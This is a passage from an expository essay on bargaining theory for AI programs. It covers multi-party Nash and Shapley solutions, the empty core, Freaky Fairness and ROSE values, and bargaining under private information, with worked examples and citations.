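An AI system could also lose the option before anyone answers these questions. For good safety reasons, a developer might forbid its system to change its values without human approval. If a conflict then cut the system off from the people in charge, it couldn't adopt a surrogate goal even if that would protect everyone. The agenda suggests an exception for that case and includes plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe improvements. In the group's experience,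 those models have mostly reasoned poorly about the subject, even when given substantial background material.

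## Does the solution extend to three or more parties?

Every rule so far divides gains between two parties. Suppose a third program, C, also needs time on the machine that A and B share, and the machine stands idle unless all three agree. A's and C's utilities each equal their share of the time, and B's is still the square root of its share. Nash's rule now maximizes the product of three gains, which gives A and C 0.4 of the time each and B 0.2.

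For any number of parties, this rule is the only one that satisfies Nash's four conditions, and the proof is almost the same. With three parties, the point (1, 1, 1) replaces (1, 1), and the plane uA + uB + uC = 3 replaces the line uA + uB = 2.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule extends less well. Suppose the machine can run A or B but not both, and C gets a utility of 1 whichever of them runs. If A runs with probability p and B with probability q, then A, B and C get expected utilities of p, q and p + q. Each could get at most 1, so the rule requires these three numbers to be equal, which happens only if the machine stays idle. Under Nash's rule, A and B each run with probability 1/2, and C gets 1.

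With three or more parties, the outcome also depends on who counts as a party. If A and B are the only parties and each one's utility equals its share of the time, Nash's rule splits the time equally. If B replaces itself with two such programs that must both agree, the rule gives A a third and the two new programs two thirds between them. Programs can split themselves up like this more easily than people can.

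All of this assumes that no pair can gain anything by acting without the third party. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, call a subgroup "ineffective" if its members can get only their disagreement payoffs by acting together. When some subgroups are effective, the feasible set and the disagreement point no longer fully describe the bargaining problem.

### Two against one

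Suppose any two of the three programs can decide how to divide the whole unit, and each program's utility equals its share. An equal split gives everyone a third, but A and B can take half each and leave C with nothing. C can then offer A 0.6 and keep 0.4, which is better for both. That leaves B with nothing, so B offers C half, and so on.

No division ends this cycle. The core is the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on for all its members by acting alone. For a division to be in the core, A and B together must get at least 1, and so must A and C, and B and C. Adding the three conditions counts each party twice, so

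2(xA + xB + xC) ≥ 3.

The shares would have to add up to at least 1.5, but there is only one unit, so the core is empty.

If a pair could secure only part of the unit by itself, the same calculation shows that the core would be empty if that part were more than two thirds. At two thirds or less, the core would include the equal split. With only two parties, by contrast, the core contains every efficient division that leaves neither party below the disagreement point, so it doesn't help them choose.

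If the core is empty, three parties can still agree, but whatever deal they reach, two of them could do better by abandoning it.

### An average over all orders

In 1953, the year of Nash's paper on threats, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that gives an answer even when the core is empty. It applies when the parties can pay each other. Let v(S) be the worth of a group S, meaning the total its members can get by working together. Four conditions determine the rule:

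- Efficiency: the parties' shares add up to the worth of the whole group.
- Symmetry: two parties get the same if they add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them.
- Null player: a party that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the parties play two games, each party's share of the combined game is the sum of its shares in the two.

The only rule that meets all four, the Shapley value, gives party i

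Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of parties, the sum runs over all groups S that don't contain i, and s is the size of S. If the parties arrive one at a time in a random order, the first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The second is the amount that i adds on arrival. The Shapley value is therefore each party's average contribution over all orders.

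In the majority example, a party adds 1 if it arrives second, because it turns a single program into a majority, and nothing if it arrives first or last. Each party is second in two of the six orders, so each gets a third.

The same example shows why no other rule works. In a simpler game, a fixed group earns 1 if all its members take part, and nobody else matters. Symmetry, efficiency and the null-player condition require an equal split within that group. Adding the three games in which the fixed group is a pair, then subtracting twice the game in which it is all three parties, gives the majority game, because every pair is then worth 1 and the whole group is worth 3 − 2 = 1. By additivity, A must get ½ + ½ − ⅔, or one third. Every game with transferable utility can be built from these simpler games in the same way.

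This proof relies mostly on additivity, which is the hardest of the four conditions to defend as a matter of fairness. Additivity prevents the parties from making up for a bad result in one game with a better share of another.

Even when the core isn't empty, the Shapley value may lie outside it. Suppose A owns the machine, and a pair can use it only if the pair includes A. In the core, A gets everything, because B and C can each replace the other and will underbid each other until neither gets anything. Under the Shapley value, A gets two thirds and B and C get a sixth each. A and B then have 5/6 between them but could have 1 if they left C out. Anyone who thinks B and C should get something has to accept a division that A and one of them would like to overturn.

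The worth of a group is also harder to define when outsiders can hurt it. The many-party version of the CoCo value treats the group as one player and everyone else as another, and uses the group's CoCo value in that two-player game as its worth. Shapley's formula then divides the total among individuals. Like the two-party version, this one rewards parties for being able to harm others.

### When the parties can't pay each other

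*Decentralized multilateral bargaining*, a set of slides, assigns Nash's solution to problems that require unanimity and the Shapley value to those where subgroups can act and utility is transferable. For problems where subgroups can act but utility is not transferable, Harsanyi, Shapley, and Maschler and Owen proposed the three main candidates. All three agree with Nash's solution when unanimity is required, but none guarantees a single answer in every game.

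Shapley's 1969 extension assigns an exchange rate to each party's utility and calculates the ordinary Shapley value as if the parties could make payments at those rates. If the parties can reach the result without any payments, it counts as a solution. Otherwise, the exchange rates have to change.

Harsanyi's 1963 extension defines each party's payoff as the sum of the "dividends" it receives from every group it belongs to. Each group gives its members equal dividends, measured at the exchange rates, and must be able to achieve its members' accumulated dividends.

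In *Values for Games without Sidepayments*, Roth (1980) used three-party examples to argue that both extensions can give highly counterintuitive results. In one version of the best-known example, A and B can make a deal that gives them 0.5 each. Either of them can instead make a deal with C that gives C 0.9 and the other party 0.1. A party alone gets nothing, and all three together can only choose one of these deals or hold a lottery over them.

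At equal exchange rates, every pair has a total of 1, as in the majority game. Shapley's extension therefore gives each party a third, which the three can achieve by a lottery. But A and B can each get 0.5 without C, which both prefer to a third, and neither can do better with C. Roth concluded that rational players would choose the deal between A and B.

The trouble comes from counting the 0.9 that C gets from a deal with A as if C could share it. Harsanyi's extension instead counts only what A and C can gain equally, which is at most 0.1 each. That is the dividend each of them gets from their pair. B and C also get 0.1 each from theirs, and A and B get 0.5 each. These dividends give A and B 0.6 each and C 0.2, a total of 1.4. Since the whole group can reach only 1, its own dividend is about −0.133 each, and the final payoffs are 0.467, 0.467 and 0.067.

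Hart (1985), in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, calculated Harsanyi's solutions for the disputed examples and found that the difficulties "disappear". In the version above, they only shrink, because A and B still get slightly less than they could take for themselves. If A and B got nothing from a deal with C, Harsanyi's extension would give them exactly half each, while Shapley's would still give everyone a third.

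Aumann (1985), in *On the Non-transferable Utility Value*, defended Shapley's extension. His argument, as game theorists usually recount it, is that A can't be sure of B. Suppose C approaches A first and offers the deal that gives A a payoff of p. If A refuses, C will make the same offer to B, and if B accepts, A gets nothing. A should therefore accept if

p > 0.5 × (1 − q),

where q is the probability that B would accept. B faces the same choice if C approaches B first, so C has a real chance of joining the winning pair.

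This argument is less convincing when p is smaller. If p is 0.45, A should accept C's offer whenever it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that B would accept it. If p is 0.1, the chance has to be above 80 percent. If p is zero, fear of being left out gives A no reason to accept. Yet Shapley's extension gives C a third in all these cases. I think Aumann's argument shows that the deal between A and B isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show that each party should expect a third.

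The dispute didn't establish any one extension as the accepted successor to Nash's rule. In *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game*, Salamanca derives Maschler and Owen's value from a different principle, in which each party has an equal chance to dictate the terms as long as the others are willing to take part. With transferable utility, the same principle gives the Shapley value.

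### Taking turns with three parties

In *Comments on Roth's Paper, "Values for Games without Side Payments"*, Harsanyi (1980) argued that cooperative solution concepts often lead to difficulties like those in Roth's example, and that the best way to avoid them is to model the bargaining itself. Rubinstein's model of alternating offers does this, but it has a unique result for two parties and not for three.

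Suppose A, B and C take turns proposing how to divide one unit, everyone has to accept, and a unit received one round later is worth d to each of them. If d is above one half, every division can be an equilibrium, including one that gives A the whole unit. The argument, usually credited to the economist Avner Shaked, works as follows:

1. Choose any division. Everyone proposes it and accepts it.
2. If someone proposes a different division, at least one of the two responders gets half or less under it. That responder refuses.
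3. From then on, everyone proposes giving the whole unit to the party that refused. This is worth d to that party, which is more than the half or less that it turned down.
4. If someone departs from the new plan, the parties treat that proposal in the same way, with a new party to reward.

A proposer therefore never gains by departing from the plan, and the parties' threats to refuse are credible. The plan wouldn't work with only two parties. If d is 0.9, a proposer can offer the single responder 0.91, which is more than the responder could gain by waiting, and keep 0.09. With two responders, the proposer would have to offer each of them more than 0.9, which adds up to more than the whole.

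One way to restore a unique result is to require stationary strategies, in which a party's proposals and acceptances can't depend on past rounds. The proposer then keeps 1/(1 + d + d²), the next party in line gets d times the proposer's share, and the last gets d² times the proposer's share. When d is 0.9, the shares are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, and they approach a third each as d approaches 1. But stationarity rules out the rewards in step 3 by assumption, and there is no obvious reason for a program that can read the record of a negotiation to ignore it.

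Changing the procedure gives a better reason for a unique result. Tyson lists Krishna and Serrano (1996) among those who extended Rubinstein's model to more bargainers. In their version, a party that accepts its share can leave with it, while the others continue to bargain over the rest. Suppose A offers y to each of the others. If B accepts and C refuses, C makes the next offer to A, with 1 − y left to divide. By Rubinstein's formula, C then gets (1 − y)/(1 + d), one round later. C is indifferent between accepting and refusing when

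y = d(1 − y)/(1 + d), or y = d/(1 + 2d).

When d is 0.9, A keeps 0.36 and the others get 0.32 each. The rewards for refusing no longer work, because C can't use B's share as a reward once B has left with it.

### Deals that leave someone out

So far, a deal has required everyone's acceptance. If a smaller group can make its own deal, it may do so even when including everyone would create more. Suppose A, B and C can get 1 together, A and B can get 0.8 without C, and no other group can get anything. The core, which is the set of divisions that no group can improve on by making its own deal, isn't empty here. It contains every division of the 1 that gives A and B at least 0.8 between them.

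The economists Chatterjee, Dutta, Ray and Sengupta analyzed this kind of bargaining in 1993. In their model, a party proposes a group and a division, and the first member to refuse makes the next proposal. Suppose again that strategies are stationary and d is 0.9. If A proposes a deal with B alone, A keeps 0.8/1.9, or about 0.42, and B gets 0.38, just enough to make B accept.

To include C, A would also have to offer C enough to accept. If C refused, it could propose a deal for all three, give A and B 0.38 each and keep about 0.24. A would therefore have to offer C 0.9 times that, or about 0.22. This is more than the 0.2 that C adds, so A leaves C out and the parties forgo that 0.2.

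More patience doesn't remove the waste. As d approaches 1, A loses less by including C, but still does slightly better by leaving C out. The waste depends on A and B ending negotiations once they have signed. If they could continue negotiating, all three would gain from a further deal that brought C in.

In Nash's solution, bargainers always reach the Pareto frontier because Nash assumed this as an axiom. When smaller groups of the parties can act on their own, the parties may fail to reach the frontier even if they are all fully informed and patient.

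### Which threats should count?

Ray and Vohra return to Nash's axiomatic approach and add the threats that subgroups can make. They show that, among the outcomes no subgroup would block, their conditions select the one with the largest product of the parties' gains over their individual disagreement payoffs. A subgroup blocks an outcome if it has a threat that would leave all its members better off.

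A group's threat therefore works like an exit option in two-party bargaining. It limits the agreement but is not subtracted from the payoffs before they are multiplied.

This follows from a condition that Ray and Vohra call the expansion axiom. Suppose the rule would choose x from two unblocked outcomes, x and y. Then it must be possible to multiply each party's payoffs in both outcomes by some number greater than 1, without changing the threats, so that the rule still chooses x. In their example, x is (3, 3, 1) and y is (2, 2, 4), and the first two parties have threats worth 1 each on average. The axiom excludes a rule that subtracts those threats and then multiplies the results. Such a rule would rank the outcomes equally, because 2 × 2 × 1 and 1 × 1 × 4 are both 4. But if every payoff doubled, y would win by 72 to 50, and y would also win with any other multipliers greater than 1.

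The answer still depends on what a subgroup can credibly threaten. Ray and Vohra illustrate this with the game in which A and B can get 0.8 without C. If A and B can threaten any division of the 0.8, the parties must choose from the core, where (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) has the largest product. Compte and Jehiel (2010) reached the same outcome by studying a bargaining process.

Ray and Vohra argue that A and B would also have to bargain with each other. Under Nash's rule, they would split the 0.8 equally, so their only credible threat is (0.4, 0.4). Giving A 0.4 is enough to prevent this, because A then gains nothing by leaving with B. The product is now largest at two points, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3).

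| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's product, ignoring what A and B can do alone | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Largest product in the core | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Ray and Vohra | 0.4 or 0.3 | 0.3 or 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Pre-kernel | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Shapley value | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.067 |

The pre-kernel, an older rule, takes the parties two at a time, credits each with what it could get without the other, and splits the rest of their combined share equally. Across the five rules, C's share ranges from about a fifteenth to a third, although all five use the same payoffs and treat identical parties alike in some sense.

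Ray and Vohra's rule always has a solution when utility is transferable and separate groups never lose by merging, even if the core is empty. But in their example, it treats A and B alike only in that either of them may get the larger share. If A gets the larger share and B gets only 0.3, B could offer A 0.45 to leave with it and keep 0.35, and both would gain. The rule excludes this threat by assuming that A and B would insist on an equal split between themselves, which seems doubtful when B would otherwise get less.

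The problem is worse in the majority game. Any two parties can credibly threaten to split the total equally between themselves, so the rule accepts only outcomes in which two parties get half each. There are three such outcomes, and each leaves a different party with nothing. A lottery among them would give everyone a third on average, but any two parties would rather agree on half each before the draw.

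Ray and Vohra's theory also covers only threats from within a group. It leaves out cases where some members break away and join outsiders, because including them would prevent the theory from working upward from the smallest groups.

### Freaky Fairness

In July 2009, a few days after asking whether fairness could be solved, cousin_it proposed a program for any number of players with transferable utility. A player that runs the program, called Freaky Fairness, receives everyone's source code and does the following:

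1. It calculates every group's security value, the total that the group can guarantee itself whatever the others do.
2. It classifies players that run an exact copy of Freaky Fairness as friends and all others as enemies.
3. If there are no enemies, it helps to produce the largest total and makes payments so that everyone ends up with their Shapley value, based on the security values.
4. If there are enemies, it joins its friends in holding the enemies' combined payoff down to their security value.

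The author claimed that the players would reach an efficient outcome and that no player or group could gain by deviating. According to the proof, a group that deviates gets at most its security value, and its members' Shapley shares from cooperating add up to at least that much.

The second half of that argument is wrong. In *Freaky unfairness*, the LessWrong user benelliott gave a counterexample in which three players each nominate someone, possibly themselves. A player with at least two nominations wins $300, and if nobody has two, nobody wins. Any pair can guarantee itself $300, so this is the majority game again and the Shapley value is $100 each. Two players who abandon Freaky Fairness can nominate one of themselves and split the $300, getting $150 each, and the third can't stop them.

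In January 2011, cousin_it accepted the correction and added a note to the original post. He had wrongly assumed that the Shapley value gives every group at least its security value. No other division would work either, because three players can't split $300 so that every pair gets all of it.

Freaky Fairness still works against a single deviator. When separate groups never lose by merging, a player adds at least its own security value to any group it joins. Its Shapley value is an average of these contributions, so it is at least what the player would get as the only enemy. As a commenter on the correction pointed out, running Freaky Fairness is therefore an ordinary program equilibrium with an efficient outcome, but not a strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group can gain by deviating together.

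When the core is empty, no program is safe against groups. Whatever the players run, some group gets less than its security value, and its members could switch to programs that secure that amount and share the gain. When the core isn't empty, replacing the Shapley shares with a division in the core makes the program safe against groups too. But in the example where A owns the machine, the only such division gives A everything, so protecting the agreement against groups would mean giving up what made the shares look fair.

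Ordinary program equilibrium also doesn't explain why each player should get its Shapley value. With three players, as with two, programs can enforce any feasible division that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself.

### A bomb in the group house

Diffractor's ROSE value was meant to stop two parties from profiting by inventing ways to hurt each other. An obvious way to extend it to more parties is to use each group's ROSE value against everyone else as that group's worth, then apply Shapley's formula. This keeps most of the two-party rule's properties, but it can give a party less than its maximin value.

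Diffractor's counterexample is a group house with a bomb, which counts as a player. Suppose there are two housemates. If the bomb explodes, every player gets $0. Otherwise each housemate gets $10 and the bomb gets −$1, so it explodes unless someone pays it a dollar. The bomb's maximin value is $0, since it can always explode.

While the bomb is on the second housemate's side, that side would prevent the explosion for its own sake and bear the cost, leaving the first housemate with the full $10. If the bomb joins the first housemate instead, their side bears the cost and is worth only $9, so the bomb's contribution is −$1. The bomb contributes 0 if it arrives first or last, so its average over all orders is about −$0.33. With nine housemates, it would be −$0.80. The bomb therefore does better by exploding, and the housemates lose everything because of a $1 cost.

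The repair keeps the random order but changes what each party can claim. The parties commit one after another, and each can pay later parties just enough to cooperate. For three parties who commit in the order 1, 2, 3, let R(u) be the highest value of u that party 3 can produce, given what the others have committed to. The most that parties 1 and 2 can jointly extract is

E₁₂ = max over both their plans of [R(u₁ + u₂ + u₃) − R(u₃)].

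Party 1 alone can extract

E₁ = max over 1's plan of {max over 2's plan of [R(u₁ + u₂ + u₃) − R(u₃)] − max over 2's plan of [R(u₂ + u₃) − R(u₃)]}.

The part after the second minus sign in E₁'s outer brackets is what party 2 could extract from party 3 without helping party 1, so party 1 has to leave party 2 that much. Party 1 gets E₁, party 2 gets E₁₂ − E₁, and party 3 gets the rest of the largest total. Each party's ROSE value is the average of what it gets over all orders.

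In the group house, suppose the order is first housemate, bomb, second housemate. The first housemate can extract $9 either alone or together with the bomb, because the bomb could get 0 without helping. The bomb therefore gets 0 instead of −$1. It also gets 0 in every other order. Each housemate gets $9.50 on average, so they split the $1 cost equally.

Diffractor proved that the repaired rule always divides the largest possible total and gives every party at least its maximin value. It treats identical parties alike, ignores parties that can do nothing and gain nothing, and changes only slightly when payoffs change slightly. Buttons that destroy other parties' utility unconditionally have no effect, however many parties have them. No one has proved that this is the only many-party rule with these properties.

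The guarantee protects individuals but not groups. In the $300 nomination game, the three players are identical and the rule is efficient, so each gets $100. But any two can do better by leaving the third out.

The calculation also becomes harder as parties join. Freaky Fairness requires a security value for every group, and 20 players can form more than a million groups. The ROSE value averages over orderings of the players, and ten players have more than 3.6 million orderings. A random sample of orderings would give an approximation, but Diffractor left open whether there is an efficient way to calculate the value for even one ordering.

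Without transferable utility, a ROSE outcome might not always exist. Like Shapley's extension, the method requires exchange rates at which the parties can actually reach the calculated payoffs. Diffractor proved that such rates exist for any rule that meets certain conditions, but the ROSE value fails one of them.

The condition concerns a party whose exchange rate is zero, so its utility has no weight. If this party can still help others a little, the rule must give it a positive amount of the imaginary currency. Converting that amount back into utility means dividing by the exchange rate, so the party's calculated payoff grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. No feasible outcome can match such a payoff. The proof can therefore ignore exchange rates near zero, where the calculation would otherwise fail.

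Under the ROSE value, others pay a party only the minimum needed to get its help, as with the baker who made a one-cent profit. As the party's exchange rate approaches zero, so does that payment, so their ratio isn't necessarily large. Diffractor expected that a more careful argument could save most of the proof, but didn't provide one.

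## What is left when the parties lack information about each other?

Every rule so far takes the parties' utilities as known. Suppose instead that A owns an indivisible slot on the machine, and B wants to buy it. The slot is worth c to A and v to B in money, and each program knows only its own value. As far as the other can tell, that value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If both programs knew both values, then under Nash's rule B would buy the slot at the midpoint, (c + v)/2, whenever v is greater than c, and each would gain half the difference.

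A mediator could ask both programs for their numbers and apply Nash's rule to the answers. But A would gain by overstating c, which raises the price, and B would gain by understating v. If c is 0.4 and v is 0.6, misstating each by just over 0.1 in these directions prevents a sale that would have benefited both. Cases like this are why the commenter who called the two-party problem solved needed to limit the claim to "perfect information".

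### Why honesty has to be paid for

Game theorists call a party's private information its type. Here A's type is c and B's type is v. A procedure is incentive-compatible if each party does best by reporting its type truthfully, provided it expects the other to do the same. The mediator's midpoint rule is not incentive-compatible.

The revelation principle, the idea behind Wei Dai's proposed rule, makes it possible to study every bargaining procedure at once. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a mediator could ask the parties for their types, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. A party that gained by lying to this mediator would also have gained by acting differently in the original procedure, so the original behavior wouldn't have been an equilibrium. Therefore, no bargaining procedure can achieve anything that an incentive-compatible rule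 can't.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, used this principle to prove that no procedure can have all of the following properties:

- The slot changes hands whenever B values it more than A, and never otherwise.
- Each party expects not to lose by taking part, once it knows its own type.
- No outsider adds money.

The proof depends on how much each party must gain from reporting its value honestly. A buyer that values the slot at v + e, where e is tiny, could report v instead. It would then get the slot as often and pay as much as a buyer whose value is v, but the slot would be worth e more to it. Honest reporting must therefore earn it at least what the buyer with value v earns, plus e times that buyer's chance of getting the slot.

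Under an efficient rule, a buyer with value v gets the slot whenever c is below v, which has probability v. Adding up these probabilities from 0 to v gives an expected gain of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all values of v. By the same reasoning, sellers must also average at least 1/6, so the two parties need at least 1/3 between them. But efficient trade creates only 1/6 on average, because v exceeds c half the time, and by an average of 1/3 when it does. An outsider would have to supply the missing 1/6.

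For other distributions, the shortfall is the integral of

F(t)(1 − G(t)),

where F(t) is the chance that A's cost is below t and G(t) is the chance that B's value is below t. The integral runs from B's lowest possible value to A's highest possible cost. It is positive whenever the two ranges overlap and every number in each range is possible.

Without the second condition, the theorem can fail. Suppose A's cost is either 1 or 4 and B's value is either 0 or 3, each with probability one half. At a fixed price of 2, they trade exactly when both gain, and neither has a reason to lie. The theorem may therefore not apply to programs whose values come from a short list, but even a small chance of every value in between makes it apply again.

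The theorem also assumes that the parties are indifferent to risk and value money at a constant rate. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption about money and assume that a richer party would pay more for the good. Efficient trade is then possible if the parties' utilities don't depend too strongly on their private information. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* also lists other economists' ways around the theorem. For example, trade comes close to full efficiency when there are many buyers and sellers.

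### The best rule available

A and B have to give up some worthwhile trades. In the uniform example, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the difference between v and c must average at least 1/2 across the trades that take place. A and B should drop the trades with the smallest differences, since these create the least value and pull the average down the most.

If trade takes place only when v exceeds c by at least g, the average difference between v and c in completed trades is g + (1 − g)/3. This equals 1/2 when g is 1/4. Trade then happens with probability 9/32, and the expected total gain is 9/64, or about 0.141. The parties miss 7/16 of the worthwhile trades but lose only about 16 percent of the possible gains, because the missed trades are the least valuable.

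A simple procedure reaches this limit. In the double auction that Chatterjee and Samuelson studied, A and B name prices simultaneously, and if B's price is at least as high as A's, they trade at the average. In one equilibrium, A names 2c/3 + 1/4 and B names 2v/3 + 1/12. With a cost of 0.4 and a value of 0.6, A asks for 0.517 and B offers 0.483, so there is no sale. In general, they trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4.

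If the mediator applied Nash's rule to unverified reports, it would be running the same double auction. Nash's rule therefore works better under private information than one might expect, although it no longer gives the intended division, and the auction has other equilibria that waste more of the gains from trade.

| Procedure in the uniform example | When the slot changes hands | Expected total gain |
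|---|---|---|
| Full efficiency, with a subsidy of 1/6 | v above c | 0.167 |
| Double auction, best equilibrium | v above c by at least 1/4 | 0.141 |
| Fixed price of 0.5 | c below 0.5 and v above it | 0.125 |
| Coin toss for who names a final price | v at least (1 + c)/2 if A names it, at least 2c if B does | 0.125 |
| Broker that maximizes its own profit | v above c by at least 1/2 | 0.083 |

The last row matters for programs that can meet only through a platform. Under the policy that is best for the broker, half the possible gains are lost and the broker takes half of the rest, leaving A and B with about 0.042 between them.

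### Who owns the slot at the start

The theorem concerns an item that one party owns outright. The economists Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer showed in 1987 that the parties can reach full efficiency if they share ownership from the start.

Suppose A and B each own half of the slot, and each one's value for the whole slot is again equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Both name a price for the whole slot, and the one with the higher price buys the other's half for half the average of the two prices. A program with value w then does best to name 2w/3 + 1/6 if the other uses the same formula. Since this price rises with w, the slot always goes to the program that values it more. A program gains on average whatever its value, and the smallest average gain is 1/24, for a program with a value of 0.5.

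Sole owners always want to overstate what the asset is worth to them, while would-be buyers want to understate it. A half-owner doesn't know whether it will buy or sell, so if it exaggerates to sell at a high price, it may end up buying at that price. In this example, efficient trade is possible even with unequal shares, as long as each party starts with between about 21 and 79 percent.

As discussed earlier, ownership affects who gets what because it determines the disagreement point. With private information, it also affects how much there is to share. Little of this carries over automatically to richer negotiations. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) go beyond the two classic cases by adding a second asset. They call this a minimal step, but it increases the dimensions of each agent's type from one to three.

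A and B can also restore efficiency by committing to a rule before either learns its type. They can then make every worthwhile trade without a subsidy, and each gains 1/12 on average. But a buyer that later learns it has no use for the slot expects to lose 1/12, and would back out if it could.

### Fair before or after?

Fairness depends on when the parties judge an agreement. Before seller A learns its cost and buyer B learns its value, both prefer the double auction to a coin toss that lets the winner name a final price, because the auction gives each an average gain of 0.070 instead of 0.0625. Once A knows that its cost is 0.7, it prefers the coin toss, which gives it an average gain of 0.011 instead of 0.001. All sellers who know their cost is above 0.5 and all buyers who know their value is below 0.5 also prefer the coin toss.

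Averages like these treat a party as a single agent that might turn out to be any of its types. Once the parties learn their types, the average is of little use to a party whose type does badly. The alternative is to treat each type as having its own claim.

Harsanyi and Selten took the second approach in 1972, in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*. They modelled the negotiation as a game, found the payoffs that a particularly stable class of its equilibria could produce, and used axioms to choose among those payoffs and lotteries over them. Their solution maximizes

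Π (xₜ − dₜ)^p(t),

where the product runs over all types of both parties, xₜ is what type t expects from the agreement, dₜ is what it gets without one, and p(t) is its probability.

Besides versions of Nash's conditions, the solution rests on two new axioms, which Treutlein (2023) sets out in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. The first requires that splitting a type into two that differ in no relevant way leave the solution unchanged. Suppose A and B are dividing one unit, each one's utility equals its share, and B is equally likely to be a "red" or a "blue" program, although the colour makes no difference. If the rule multiplied the gains of A, red B and blue B, B's share would count twice and B would get two thirds. Raising each colour's gain to the power of one half makes B's share count once, so the division is equal. The second axiom requires that if the same agreement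 is the solution under two different sets of type probabilities, it is also the solution under any mixture of the two.

The exponents also make Harsanyi and Selten's rule choose differently from one based only on average gains. Suppose B has two equally likely types, and two agreements are equally good for A. The first gives B's types gains of 9 and 1, and the second gives both types 4. B's average gain is higher under the first agreement, 5 against 4, but Harsanyi and Selten's rule picks the second, because the square root of 9 × 1 is 3 and that of 4 × 4 is 4. B's developer would prefer the first agreement if choosing before knowing B's type, but a program that already knows it is the type that would gain only 1 has no reason to share that preference.

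*Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (Myerson, 1984) proposed a different generalization, usually called the neutral bargaining solution. It addresses the problem that a party's demands can reveal its private information, which doesn't arise under complete information. If A argues for the coin toss over the double auction, B can infer that A's cost is above 0.5. A may therefore do better to argue for an agreement that all of its possible types could support, which means compromising between its own interests and those of types it knows it isn't.

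Myerson's solution is the smallest set of agreements that satisfies three axioms. The first is a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second requires the solution to stay the same when probabilities and utilities change together without affecting any expected-utility comparison. The third, random dictatorship, covers cases where each party would have a clear choice if it could dictate the terms. If no incentive-compatible agreement improves on tossing a coin to decide who dictates, the coin toss counts as a solution.

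The resulting agreements are efficient and equitable in "virtual utility", which adjusts a type's utility to account for the need to stop other types from imitating it. The best rule in the uniform example makes the same kind of adjustment. It replaces A's cost c with 4c/3 and B's value v with 4v/3 − 1/3, and the slot changes hands when B's adjusted value exceeds A's adjusted cost. Equity in these adjusted units is harder to recognize as fairness than an equal split of money, because part of what a type gets depends on how tempting it is for other types to imitate it.

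There is some evidence that negotiation could lead to Myerson's solution. De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2020), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, study a two-stage game in which private information becomes verifiable by the time the parties carry out their agreement, so a contract can depend on it. Under mild conditions, every efficient limit they find as the game's frictions vanish belongs to Myerson's set. The parties in the uniform example can't write such contracts, because c and v never become verifiable.

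### Agents that never meet

Treutlein applies Harsanyi and Selten's product to agents that can't communicate. They live in a universe so large that it contains many agents that reason alike but want different things and are too far apart to affect one another. Under some theories of rational choice, an agent that decides to help others gains evidence that similar agents elsewhere will do the same. All of them could then benefit by giving some weight to each other's values, if they could settle on how much.

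In this model, an agent's type consists of its values and its circumstances. Nobody reports anything, so lying isn't a problem, but uncertainty still reduces what cooperation can achieve. Suppose there are two types, and each agent can spend resources on its own values or the other type's, with a utility equal to the square root of what it spends. If an agent thinks there is a one in two chance that another agent is of the other type, the Nash solution raises its expected utility by 41 percent. The gain falls to 5 percent if the chance is one in four, and to 0.6 percent if it is one in ten. The gains fall more slowly if utility grows with the logarithm of spending.

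The exponents have a natural meaning here, since a more probable type should occupy more places. When the two types make up three quarters and one quarter of the population, and beliefs match those shares, the solution raises the common type's expected utility from 0.75 to 0.92 and the rare type's from 0.25 to 0.39. Treutlein adds that other ideas of fairness might support different weights.

Treutlein suggests that agents might converge on the Nash solution because plausible axioms make it stand out. But any outcome that is at least as good for every type as purely selfish behaviour is also an equilibrium in the model, so the choice among divisions is as open as it was for programs that read each other's code. The model also assumes that all agents start with the same probabilities over types, which seems a strong assumption for agents that have never had contact.

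### Claims that the other party can't see clearly

Parties can also know each other's preferences fully and still fail to agree because they can't see each other's moves. Suppose A takes some of the computing time, and B learns how much only from an unreliable log. B can accept what A has taken or contest it, and contesting leaves both with nothing. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) shows that conflict must then happen with positive probability.

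In the model, A's claim x can exceed the whole unit, and accepting such a claim would leave B worse off than a conflict would. If B accepted whatever the log showed, A would claim more than the whole unit, and B would do better to contest. B therefore has to contest some of the time. In every equilibrium where B ever accepts, A claims exactly the whole unit, which leaves B indifferent between accepting and contesting. In the best of these equilibria, B accepts if the logged amount is below a cutoff and contests if it is above.

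The cutoff has to be just strict enough to stop A from claiming slightly more. If the log's errors are normally distributed, conflict occurs about 30 percent of the time when their standard deviation is 0.5, 4.5 percent when it is 0.1, and about 0.3 percent when it is 0.01. A would take a little less to avoid the conflict if B could see the difference. Announcing a smaller claim doesn't help, because A would make the same announcement whatever it had taken.

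If A and B can both see the log, repetition lets them sustain a division that leaves something for B. B contests any claim whose entry is above the cutoff, and letting one pass risks permanent conflict. If only B sees the log, many natural strategies can't stop A from claiming everything, although patient parties can make conflicts rare. If a single refusal ends the relationship permanently, the probability that it has ended approaches 1 over time.

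When A and B take turns making claims, each does better if its own claims are easy for the other to see and the other's claims are hard for it to see. A program therefore has a reason to make its own demands easy to verify and to put little effort into monitoring its partner's, even though better monitoring on both sides would reduce the waste.

### Could programs simply prove what they know?

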